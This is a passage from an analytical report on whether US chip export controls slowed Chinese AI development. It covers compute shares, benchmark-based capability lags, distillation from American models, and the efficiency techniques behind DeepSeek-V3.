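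It's harder to say how these shares changed. Epoch AI finds that the five largest American cloud companies owned 63 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. The share owned by everyone else, including all of China, therefore fell from 37 percent to 29 percent. Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If it had held the same share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, it would have had 3 to 3.75 million H100-equivalents instead of 2 million. With capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, that gap equals four to six months of growth.

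China might have lost ground even without the controls. According to McGuire, American cloud companies now spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones. He attributes the gap to China's chip shortage, but American companies also had more money to spend and more customers for AI services. If China's share would have fallen to 15 percent without the controls, they had reduced its capacity by only about a tenth by the end of 2025.

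### Before and after 2025

The legal restriction became much tighter after 2024. The million H20s that Nvidia was expected to deliver in 2024 gave Chinese companies about a sixth of the computing power they would have bought at their old share of Nvidia's sales. In 2025, Nvidia made four to five million chips, mostly from its newer Blackwell generation, with the combined computing power of around 10 million H100s. China's old share would have been 2 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies got roughly a tenth of that, perhaps 55,000 from H20s delivered before the April halt and 120,000 to 240,000 from Huawei.

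Smuggling may have hidden most of this change. If the middle estimates from the Center for a New American Security and Epoch AI are both right, smuggled chips raised China's share of new computing power to about a third of its old level in both years. These figures leave out rented computing power, which probably grew.

Chinese companies still got few chips after the US relaxed its rules in 2026. Licensed H200 sales to China made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October. That is roughly 100,000 chips, fewer than half as many as xAI's Colossus data centre held in late 2025. The US government would have allowed many more.

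The controls were weakest when Chinese companies were buying the chips for their 2023 and 2024 models. Until October 2023 they could buy H800s, which matched the H100's peak speed, and they could keep training on them for years afterwards. The H20 rule limited how quickly they could add to that stock, so its effect on training grew with each generation of models.

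## Did Chinese models fall behind because of the controls?

Chinese models were already behind American ones when the controls began. They are still behind, but by less. The controls probably explain part of the remaining gap, perhaps a few months of it at the end of 2025. The evidence is clearer that the controls limited how many users Chinese companies could serve.

### How far behind?

Researchers usually measure the gap as a capability lag, the time one group of developers takes to match another group's best model. Epoch AI calculates it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and adjusts for their difficulty. Epoch AI found that every frontier model on this index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

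The lag grew in the second half of 2025. In July, Alibaba's best Qwen3 model scored 145.3, and none of the Chinese models that Epoch AI scored did noticeably better for the rest of the year. The best American score rose from 147.4 to 154.0 over the same months. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145.3 in April, so by the end of December Chinese models were more than eight months behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found about the same gap in the spring. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

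Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced two open-weight models, Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. He takes the open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, finds the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counts the days since that model's release. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September.

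In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) did a similar calculation for Kimi K3 with two other indexes and got two very different answers.

| Chinese model | Date | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, on average | 2023–2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 4 months |
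| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | US government tests | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

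### Why the yardsticks disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3 looks best. Epoch AI's index includes very hard mathematics, and there K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Developers can also prepare for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 follow the same pattern. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 solved 74 percent of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On a private test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI is part of the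 US government, which has an interest in the answer, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

The gap looks much smaller in percentage points than in months. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, down from more than 30 points in May 2023 (Kumar and Sahu, 2026, *From Chips to LLMs*). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). The state-run China Daily gave a figure of about 3 percent in October (2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*).

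A lead of a few points can still mean a lead of many months, because scores bunch together as models approach 100 percent. On a test of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent, so GPT-5.5 made fewer than half as many mistakes. Across all its tests, CAISI's scoring implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4's.

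Every lag also grows by a day each day until the next release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. The lag was only 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model. It was shorter still on the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch, ahead of every American model except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and was about a month old.

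Averages also hide subjects where Chinese models are weak. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 came out soon afterwards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the institute and its American counterpart, found it significantly weaker than the latest American models.

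### Models the public couldn't use

All of these lags compare released models, and American companies had better ones in private. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index, on 9 June. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 would look three and a half months closer to Anthropic than it was. The February version of Mythos may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later described, as scaling01 points out, so the difference could be less than three and a half months.

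Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too. But scaling01 believes that American developers spend perhaps a month longer on safety testing, and that they were holding back their strongest models in 2026 because those models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. If so, the gap narrowed in 2026 partly because American companies released models later, and Chinese developers gained less ground than the public scores imply.

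To get around this, scaling01 also asked how long Chinese developers would need to match Mythos Preview, instead of how long ago American developers had passed Kimi K3's level. By extending each company's past progress, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match it in late December 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic announced the model in April. Moonshot may have been quicker, since K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 on Raschka's index in October, about six and a half months after the announcement, though the result might differ on another index.

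### Little effect, or a late one?

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, wrote in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in the quality of Chinese models. He relied mainly on test scores, which showed Chinese developers close behind American ones. But he thought the controls had badly hurt China's chipmakers and might have made it harder for Chinese companies to run their models for large numbers of users.

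Supporters of the controls have answered that it was too early to look for an effect, because Chinese companies were still training on chips they had bought before the US banned the H800 in October 2023. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on stockpiled H800s, according to Kumar and Sahu, and may have used H800s again for V4, which came out two and a half years after the ban. McGuire expects the shortage to worsen every year, because demand for compute grows exponentially and China's chip production doesn't. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) said compute was likely to decide the contest and argued that the controls were pushing Chinese chips further behind.

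Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but probably wouldn't stop it in the long run, because they had pushed Beijing and Chinese companies to build their own chip industry (Chan 2026).

If the controls' effect is delayed, the lag should have widened once legal supply tightened in 2025. By Epoch AI's scores, it did widen in the second half of that year, but then it narrowed. On most measures it was shorter at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, even though Chinese companies had received very few new chips legally. Smuggled and rented chips may have made up the shortfall, and American companies' habit of holding models back makes the comparison less clear. Still, the record of 2026 fits Miller's view better than McGuire's.

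Miller was less sure about the future. He conceded that American companies would build far larger clusters over the following year or two and might pull ahead. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying American models took hold. That month the US also limited rentals of chips abroad, which closes one of the main ways around the controls. So 2027 will be a better test of the late-effect argument than any year so far.

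### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has complained about chip restrictions more openly than most. In a 2024 interview, which Miller quotes, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". McGuire notes that the company named access to compute as its biggest constraint again in December 2025, in the technical paper for its V3.2 model.

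Other developers have described how the shortage affects their choices. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research on its next generation of models, while his team used most of its compute just to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same event that the gap might be widening.

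These statements are first-hand, and they come from people with little to gain by admitting weakness to their investors. But they don't show how much of the problem came from the controls and how much from a lack of money. Liang could say that money wasn't the problem, which most Chinese start-ups can't say, because DeepSeek's parent is a hedge fund. Chan attributes the start-ups' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as to the controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

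### How far behind would China have been anyway?

The lag was probably longer before the controls than after them. In August 2022, two months before the first rule, Tsinghua University and Zhipu (now Z.ai) released GLM-130B, one of the first Chinese models to match GPT-3 on English tests. GPT-3 was 26 months old by then. Training GLM-130B took about two months on 768 A100s, a cluster any large Chinese technology company could have afforded, so a lack of chips can't explain the delay.

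After ChatGPT was released, many more Chinese companies began building large language models, and they had a working example to follow. The lag would almost certainly have shrunk with or without the controls. Its shrinking is therefore weak evidence that the controls did nothing, since it might have shrunk faster without them.

Developers outside China offer a rough comparison. Mistral, the leading French company, could buy whatever Nvidia chips it could pay for. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3. Amazon has more chips than almost anyone, yet its open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Unrestricted access to chips doesn't guarantee a place near the frontier. But neither company is a good stand-in for a China without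 controls, because China would have had many more AI researchers than Mistral and several companies trying harder than Amazon to build the best open model.

Another way to estimate the effect is to convert the missing chips into months of delay. At the end of 2025, China's computing power was four to six months of growth behind where it would have been if the country had kept its old share of the world's chips. If algorithms improve just as fast in a country with fewer chips, the delay is only two or three months. And if China's share would have fallen to about 15 percent anyway, the controls delayed it by little more than a month.

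China was about eight months behind at that point, so the controls account for most of the lag under the highest of these estimates and very little of it under the lowest. The most reasonable guess seems to be that they caused two or three months of it. The calculation assumes China's best developers could use all of the country's chips, so it understates the loss for a company like DeepSeek.

### Copying from American models

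Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes this harder to interpret. A developer that trains on an American model's answers can get much of the benefit of the compute used to train that model. So Chinese models might have stayed close to the frontier even if the controls seriously weakened China's own ability to advance it.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already described campaigns that used networks of accounts to collect their models' answers. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

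Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the US in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the same report, an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

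Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 depended on distillation. The commentator She Zongming, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, quotes the company's explanation that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. He also reports that American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in the summer of 2026, and that for more than two months Chinese developers released nothing that attracted much attention. Many people took this as proof that Chinese progress had come from copying. K3.1 Pro then appeared with the defences still in place, which She Zongming takes as proof that the progress had not come from copying.

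Neither inference is safe. Two months is a normal interval between major models, and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers it had collected before the defences were in place. The defences may also fail to stop all such collection.

Test scores don't settle the question either. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, which is surprising for companies with less compute. scaling01 considered distillation as an explanation but listed several others: following is easier than leading, developers can train for the skills a public index rewards, and the comparison covered only the two Chinese companies that were improving fastest. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks. That would make sense if American models refuse such requests, because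 developers would then have no answers to copy.

Chan's view is the most persuasive. He thinks the distillation campaigns are serious but can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese researchers have published real advances that American researchers recognise. However, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that distillation plausibly contributes a lot. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the US, which includes smuggled chips and distillation. They ask how quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down. If China relied heavily on distillation, it would slow down too, because it would have no better models to copy.

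Chinese companies would probably have distilled American models even with plentiful chips, because it is cheap. If the chip shortage didn't make them do it more, distillation shortened their lag as much as it would have without the controls, and it doesn't hide much of the controls' effect. If the shortage did make them rely on it more, distillation hid part of the damage, and the few months estimated from chip counts may be closer to the truth than the test scores are.

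### Service limits, late models and idle chips

The best evidence of scarcity in China is the services its companies couldn't provide. In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped selling credit to developers for almost three weeks because it was short of server capacity. Miller thinks it probably lacked the chips for inference. He also cites Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, who said the chip deficit could slow the adoption of AI by restricting supply or raising its cost. But sudden success can overwhelm a company even without export controls, as it did OpenAI in late 2023.

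The controls may also have delayed DeepSeek's next big model. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's accelerators, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's chips. The company had hoped to release the model in May. This is the clearest known case of the controls delaying a particular Chinese model, since DeepSeek would have had little reason to try Huawei's chips if it could have bought all the H100s it wanted. But the report relies on unnamed sources, who also blamed slow preparation of the training data.

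By 2026 DeepSeek had designed V4 to run on Chinese chips when answering users. Kumar and Sahu write that the supply of those chips and the slow connections between them still limit how widely Chinese companies can deploy V4. They say that in a large model, chips can spend up to half their time exchanging data.

Publishing a model's parameters gets around some of this. CAISI ran V4 on H200s and newer B200s that it rented from a cloud provider, as any foreign customer can. A chip shortage in China therefore limits DeepSeek's own sales much more than the use of its models abroad. The shortage hasn't made V4 expensive either. V4 cost less than the closest American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

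Yet many of China's accelerators appear to be idle. Miller cites media reports that up to 80 percent may be unused, which is hard to reconcile with a severe national shortage. He points to badly managed data centres, many owned by state-owned companies, and to medium-sized ones too unreliable to serve AI models at scale. He also suggests that the controls may have contributed by convincing China's leaders that chips were important, which encouraged state-owned companies to buy chips they didn't need. He considers the evidence for this weak. Idle chips in poorly run data centres are of little use to DeepSeek or Moonshot, so China's best developers could be short of compute while other Chinese companies had more than they could use.

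## Did scarcity make AI developers more efficient?

Scarcity seems to have changed how Chinese developers saved compute, but there is little sign that it made them save more. DeepSeek wrote unusual software to get around the slow links between its H800 chips, but most of its savings came from an approach that Google had developed when it had plenty of chips. Algorithms also improved about as fast before the shortages as during them.

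### Why missing chips might help

In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, the change is "itself a spur to invention" of ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Historians have used the idea to explain why American manufacturers, who were short of workers, mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century. Critics of the export controls similarly argue that cutting off the supply of chips will lead Chinese engineers to learn to need fewer.

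The argument holds only for some kinds of technology, as Acemoglu (2009) showed in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*. Scarcity of an input encourages better technology if the technology makes an extra unit of that input less valuable, as a machine that replaces workers does, and discourages it if the technology makes an extra unit more valuable.

Better algorithms could do either. A 10 percent improvement gives a developer with 2,000 chips the equivalent of 200 more, and a developer with 100,000 chips the equivalent of 10,000 more. The small developer may value its 200 more highly, but that depends on what extra compute is worth to each of them. Call effective compute *E*, and the value of the resulting model to its developer *V*(*E*). A 1 percent improvement in algorithms is then worth about:

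0.01 × *E* × *V*′(*E*)

Here *V*′(*E*) is the value of one more unit of effective compute. Scarcity raises the reward for better algorithms only if *E* × *V*′(*E*) grows as *E* shrinks. If every doubling of effective compute adds the same value, the reward doesn't depend on chip supply. If the best model wins most of the customers, better algorithms are worth more to the company with the most chips. If customers will accept any model above a certain standard, better algorithms are worth more to a company struggling to reach it.

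Scarcity also makes invention harder, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* points out. So nobody can tell from theory alone whether a chip shortage speeds up algorithmic progress or slows it down.

If scarcity made AI developers more efficient, efficiency should have improved faster where chips were scarcer, or in ways that suited the hardware developers could still get. The change should also have started after the scarcity did. DeepSeek-V3 is a good first case to examine.

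### How DeepSeek-V3 saves compute

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. Export controls limited the size of the cluster. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who work at DeepSeek, write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

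V3 saves the most computation through a design called a mixture of experts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. Each of these layers also has one expert that processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

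The router can easily send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts each expert's score after every training step, lowering it if the expert received too many tokens and raising it if it received too few.

Another saving, multi-head latent attention, mainly helps when the model answers users. To take earlier text into account, a model keeps a set of numbers in memory for every token it has already read. V3 stores a compressed version of these numbers and expands it when needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model released in July 2024. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up about 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama. An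 H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compression lets DeepSeek serve more users with each chip.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Chips can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and the numbers take up half the memory. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so numbers have to be scaled to fit, and one extreme value can make all the others scaled with it less precise. DeepSeek limited this loss by scaling numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time.

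The H800 also loses precision when it adds up the results of 8-bit multiplications. In one of DeepSeek's tests, this caused errors of nearly 2 percent. The engineers fixed it by moving the running totals to a more precise part of the chip at regular intervals and keeping the most sensitive steps in 16 or 32 bits. In trial runs, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

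### Working around slow links

The H800's slow links are a particular problem for a mixture of experts, because the model has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers and found that moving the data would take about as long as the calculations.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work into pieces so that a chip calculates on one piece while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data and controlled them with very low-level instructions. It also restricted the router to send each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network once per server, and the links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. The engineers also avoided a common technique that splits single calculations between chips, because it relies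 heavily on the links that export controls had slowed.

### Eleven times fewer GPU-hours

DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours to train V3, which is 57 days on its cluster. Meta used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, according to the model card in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*. V3 still scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 75.9 percent to Llama's 73.3. People often cite the 11-fold difference in GPU-hours as a measure of how much more efficient the shortage made DeepSeek.

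The mixture-of-experts design accounts for almost all of the ratio. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues put the arithmetic at 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. That makes V3's main training run about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama's about ten times as large. DeepSeek did only about 17 percent more arithmetic per GPU-hour than Meta, even though 8-bit numbers could in theory have doubled the speed. So the 8-bit arithmetic and networking techniques seem to have done little more than compensate for the H800's slow links and the extra traffic between experts.

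The ratio of 11 is a crude measure of efficiency and probably overstates DeepSeek's gain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues use it as a rough compute-equivalent gain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), but they warn that the two models ran on different GPUs and differed in other methods too. They also couldn't adjust for differences in training data, which can matter a great deal. They consider a Google comparison more reliable. In it, a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same FLOP per token. In DeepSeek's own test, a small mixture-of-experts model matched a dense Llama 2 model with 40 percent of the compute, a gain of only 2.5 times.

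The choice of Llama model also matters. Meta trained a smaller version, Llama 3.1 70B, in 7 million GPU-hours, and it scored 66.4 on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek used 40% as many GPU-hours and got a much better score. Meta's largest model used more than four times as many GPU-hours as the 70B version to score seven points higher. Developers often use much more compute for small gains at the top of the range, so almost any smaller model looks efficient compared with Meta's largest.

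V3 also came out five months later than Llama 3.1. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, five months of progress would make any developer about 1.6 times as efficient.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek multiplied its GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. The company said plainly that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of developing the model.

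If final training runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu found at Z.ai and MiniMax, the full compute cost of V3 was $25 million to $45 million, excluding staff. DeepSeek also needed a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would cost about $94 million at the price of complete H100 servers.

The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of making an early R1-series model, from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 in the last stage of V3's training.

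Developing an efficiency method can take a lot of compute. DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic by training a model the size of V2, V3's predecessor, on about a trillion tokens. Comparing 8-bit with 16-bit training takes two such runs, which together use about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A company with far fewer chips than DeepSeek couldn't have done the research that made V3 cheap to train.

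### Which savings did the controls cause?

Most of the ideas in V3 are older than the controls or useful to any developer.

| Method | What it mainly saves | Where it came from | Response to the H800's slow links? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | FLOP | Academic work from 1991, then Google from 2017 | No |
| Latent attention | Memory when answering users | DeepSeek in 2024, after a simpler Google method from 2019 | No |
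| 8-bit training | Time and memory | Nvidia and others by 2022 | No |
| Overlapping calculation and data transfer | Waiting time | Older scheduling methods, which DeepSeek extended | Partly |
| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | DeepSeek in 2024 | Only partly |
| Not splitting single calculations between chips | Traffic inside servers | A choice DeepSeek made for V3 | Yes |

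Google has always had plenty of its own TPUs, and it did more than anyone to make mixtures of experts work in large language models. Sanderson and colleagues trace the design to a 1991 paper and much of the later development to Google papers from 2017 to 2022. Google also invented multi-query attention, an earlier way to reduce the memory each conversation uses, and used it in PaLM. In Google's tests, it made token generation about 12 times as fast. Nvidia's chips supported 8-bit training before DeepSeek used it, although Zhao and colleagues write that no developer had used it for a large model with public parameters.

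Even some of V3's networking techniques have less to do with export controls than they seem. The controls slowed the links inside a server, but DeepSeek's connections between servers were as fast as those in Nvidia's standard H100 servers. V3 sends each token to at most four servers, which reduces traffic between servers and would help an H100 cluster too. It would probably help more there, because the links that pass the token on inside each server would be faster.

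The low-level programming is better evidence for induced innovation. A company that could buy H100s would have had much less reason to control a chip's processing units by hand, or to avoid the usual way of splitting calculations. DeepSeek's engineers say they designed V3 around the hardware's limits. Scarcity therefore seems to have changed the direction of their work, but the low-level programming made slow chips usable and explains little of the factor of 11.

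Scarcity may also have influenced which known methods developers chose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible. Meta was buying hundreds of thousands of H100s and had enough compute for the extra FLOP a dense model needs. DeepSeek had to use a mixture of experts to get a model of the same quality. A shortage could plausibly make developers more efficient in this way, by pushing them to adopt difficult methods that richer companies can put off.

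Developers with plentiful chips also adopted mixture-of-experts designs. Google used one for Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, ten months before DeepSeek-V3, and Meta switched to one with Llama 4 in April 2025, when it had more chips than ever. DeepSeek's success may have encouraged Meta to switch.

### Training on weaker chips at Tencent

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, is a second test. It is a mixture-of-experts model trained on H20s, which were much weaker still. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) studied the published code and argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that better software had eroded the advantage that export controls were meant to protect.

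The code shows that Tencent did this with the mixture of experts, 16-bit arithmetic, a Microsoft software library that divides a model among many chips, and direct data transfers between GPUs' memories. These methods were standard, and several came from American companies. Tencent didn't use DeepSeek's 8-bit training, and nothing that Gupta and colleagues describe was new. Their evidence is that Chinese engineers adopted efficient software, which may have had nothing to do with the controls.

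Gupta and colleagues also overstate the H20's performance. They put it at three-quarters of the H100's, but its peak speed is only 15 percent of the H100's. The H20 has more memory than the usual H100, 96 gigabytes against 80, which makes it easier to fit a large model onto a few chips but doesn't make up for its slower arithmetic.

Tencent reported that Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters for each token and trained on 7 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the run took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35 percent of peak speed, that would take 5,400 H20s or about 800 H100s 90 days. Better software didn't remove this difference. Tencent presumably made up for slow chips by using more of them, which a company of its size could afford.

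Gupta and colleagues add that American university laboratories rely on the same kind of tricks because they can't get the best chips either. That fits the hypothesis and suggests a cleaner comparison than the one between countries, because American universities and companies work under the same laws but have very different numbers of chips.

### What Chinese developers did after each new rule

DeepSeek and Tencent are only two examples, and they are known because they succeeded. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) look for a wider reaction in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They count "forks" on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. A fork is a personal copy of a project that a developer makes to use or change, so forks are a sign of interest.

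They looked at the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, and the chip export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After these events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. They compared the language-model projects with other software to check that Chinese developers weren't just becoming more active on GitHub in general. The difference between the countries was largest around the events that restricted chips directly.

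This design compares how two groups change at the same time, so constant differences between them don't affect the result. It can show that Chinese interest in open language models rose around the time of the new rules. Concluding that the rules caused the rise also requires assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount without them. That assumption fails if another event in the same weeks affected one group more. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four events. A famous Chinese release would have drawn Chinese developers to language models whatever the US had done.

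The way Jin and colleagues identify countries is a bigger problem. GitHub doesn't record where a developer is, so they counted every fork in the 18 hours before 6 p.m. as Chinese and every fork in the six hours after it as American. GitHub's records use universal time, and if Jin and colleagues did too, their Chinese group includes the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise in interest in language models would then add more forks to the Chinese group than to the American one, even if nobody in China had reacted.

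Jin and colleagues also counted research papers on ways to save compute. As the hypothesis predicts, Chinese output rose relative to American output from late 2022 on topics such as compressing models, efficient inference and adapting models without retraining all their parameters. But they compared numbers of papers, not each topic's share of a country's AI research. If China produces 1,000 papers on compression and the US 800, and both countries double their output on every subject, the gap grows from 200 to 400 without any researcher changing topic. Chinese AI research was growing quickly anyway, so the counts can't distinguish a move towards efficiency from general growth.

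Demand could also explain the timing, since ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first export rule and made cheaper ways of running large models valuable everywhere. One of the best-known, vLLM, came from the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and, according to Jin and colleagues, lets the same chips handle two to four times as many requests. The worldwide shortage of H100s may have encouraged work like this in America too, in which case comparing America with China would understate the effect of scarcity.

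### Progress before the shortages

Algorithms were improving quickly when chips were easy to get. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the compute needed to match a leading 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms have made compute for language models about three times as productive every year since 2012. Developers had good reason to care about efficiency throughout, since a better algorithm let them train a better model on the same budget.

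There is no clear sign that efficiency improved faster once chips became scarce. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that improvements shared by the whole field made compute 7.5 times as productive between early 2023 and late 2024. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the earlier rate, though the paper uses test scores and a different set of models. It also estimates that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Microsoft 60.5 times. This is the reverse of what we would expect if scarcity made developers more efficient, although Microsoft's published models are mostly small, and high efficiency seems easier to achieve with small models.

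Scarcity could have had an effect even though the rate of efficiency improvement stayed steady. It could have pushed researchers towards efficiency while also depriving them of the compute they needed for experiments, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Nobody has separated them. But anyone who claims that scarcity made the field as a whole much more efficient has to explain why the average rate of improvement didn't rise.

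### Where the savings went

Developers who learn to train a model with less compute usually train a larger model instead of training the same one on fewer chips. DeepSeek released V2, an efficient mixture-of-experts model, in May 2024. V3 came out seven months later with 671 billion parameters, up from 236 billion. Each token took 250 billion FLOP, up from 155 billion, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, up from 8.1 trillion. V3's training run therefore used about three times as much compute as V2's, even though V3 kept all of V2's efficiency improvements and added several more.

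DeepSeek's engineers also present DualPipe and the networking software as ways to make the model larger without extra overhead. Their network design had room for eight times as many GPUs as they could get. Better algorithms made each of DeepSeek's chips more useful, which in Acemoglu's terms gave the company more reason to want chips.

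## Can better algorithms make up for missing chips?

Better algorithms can make up for missing chips when a developer wants to match a model that already exists. They help much less in a race to build the best model, because rivals with more chips can use the same methods. The most important improvements so far also seem to help more in larger training runs.

### A 22,000-fold gain that nobody observed

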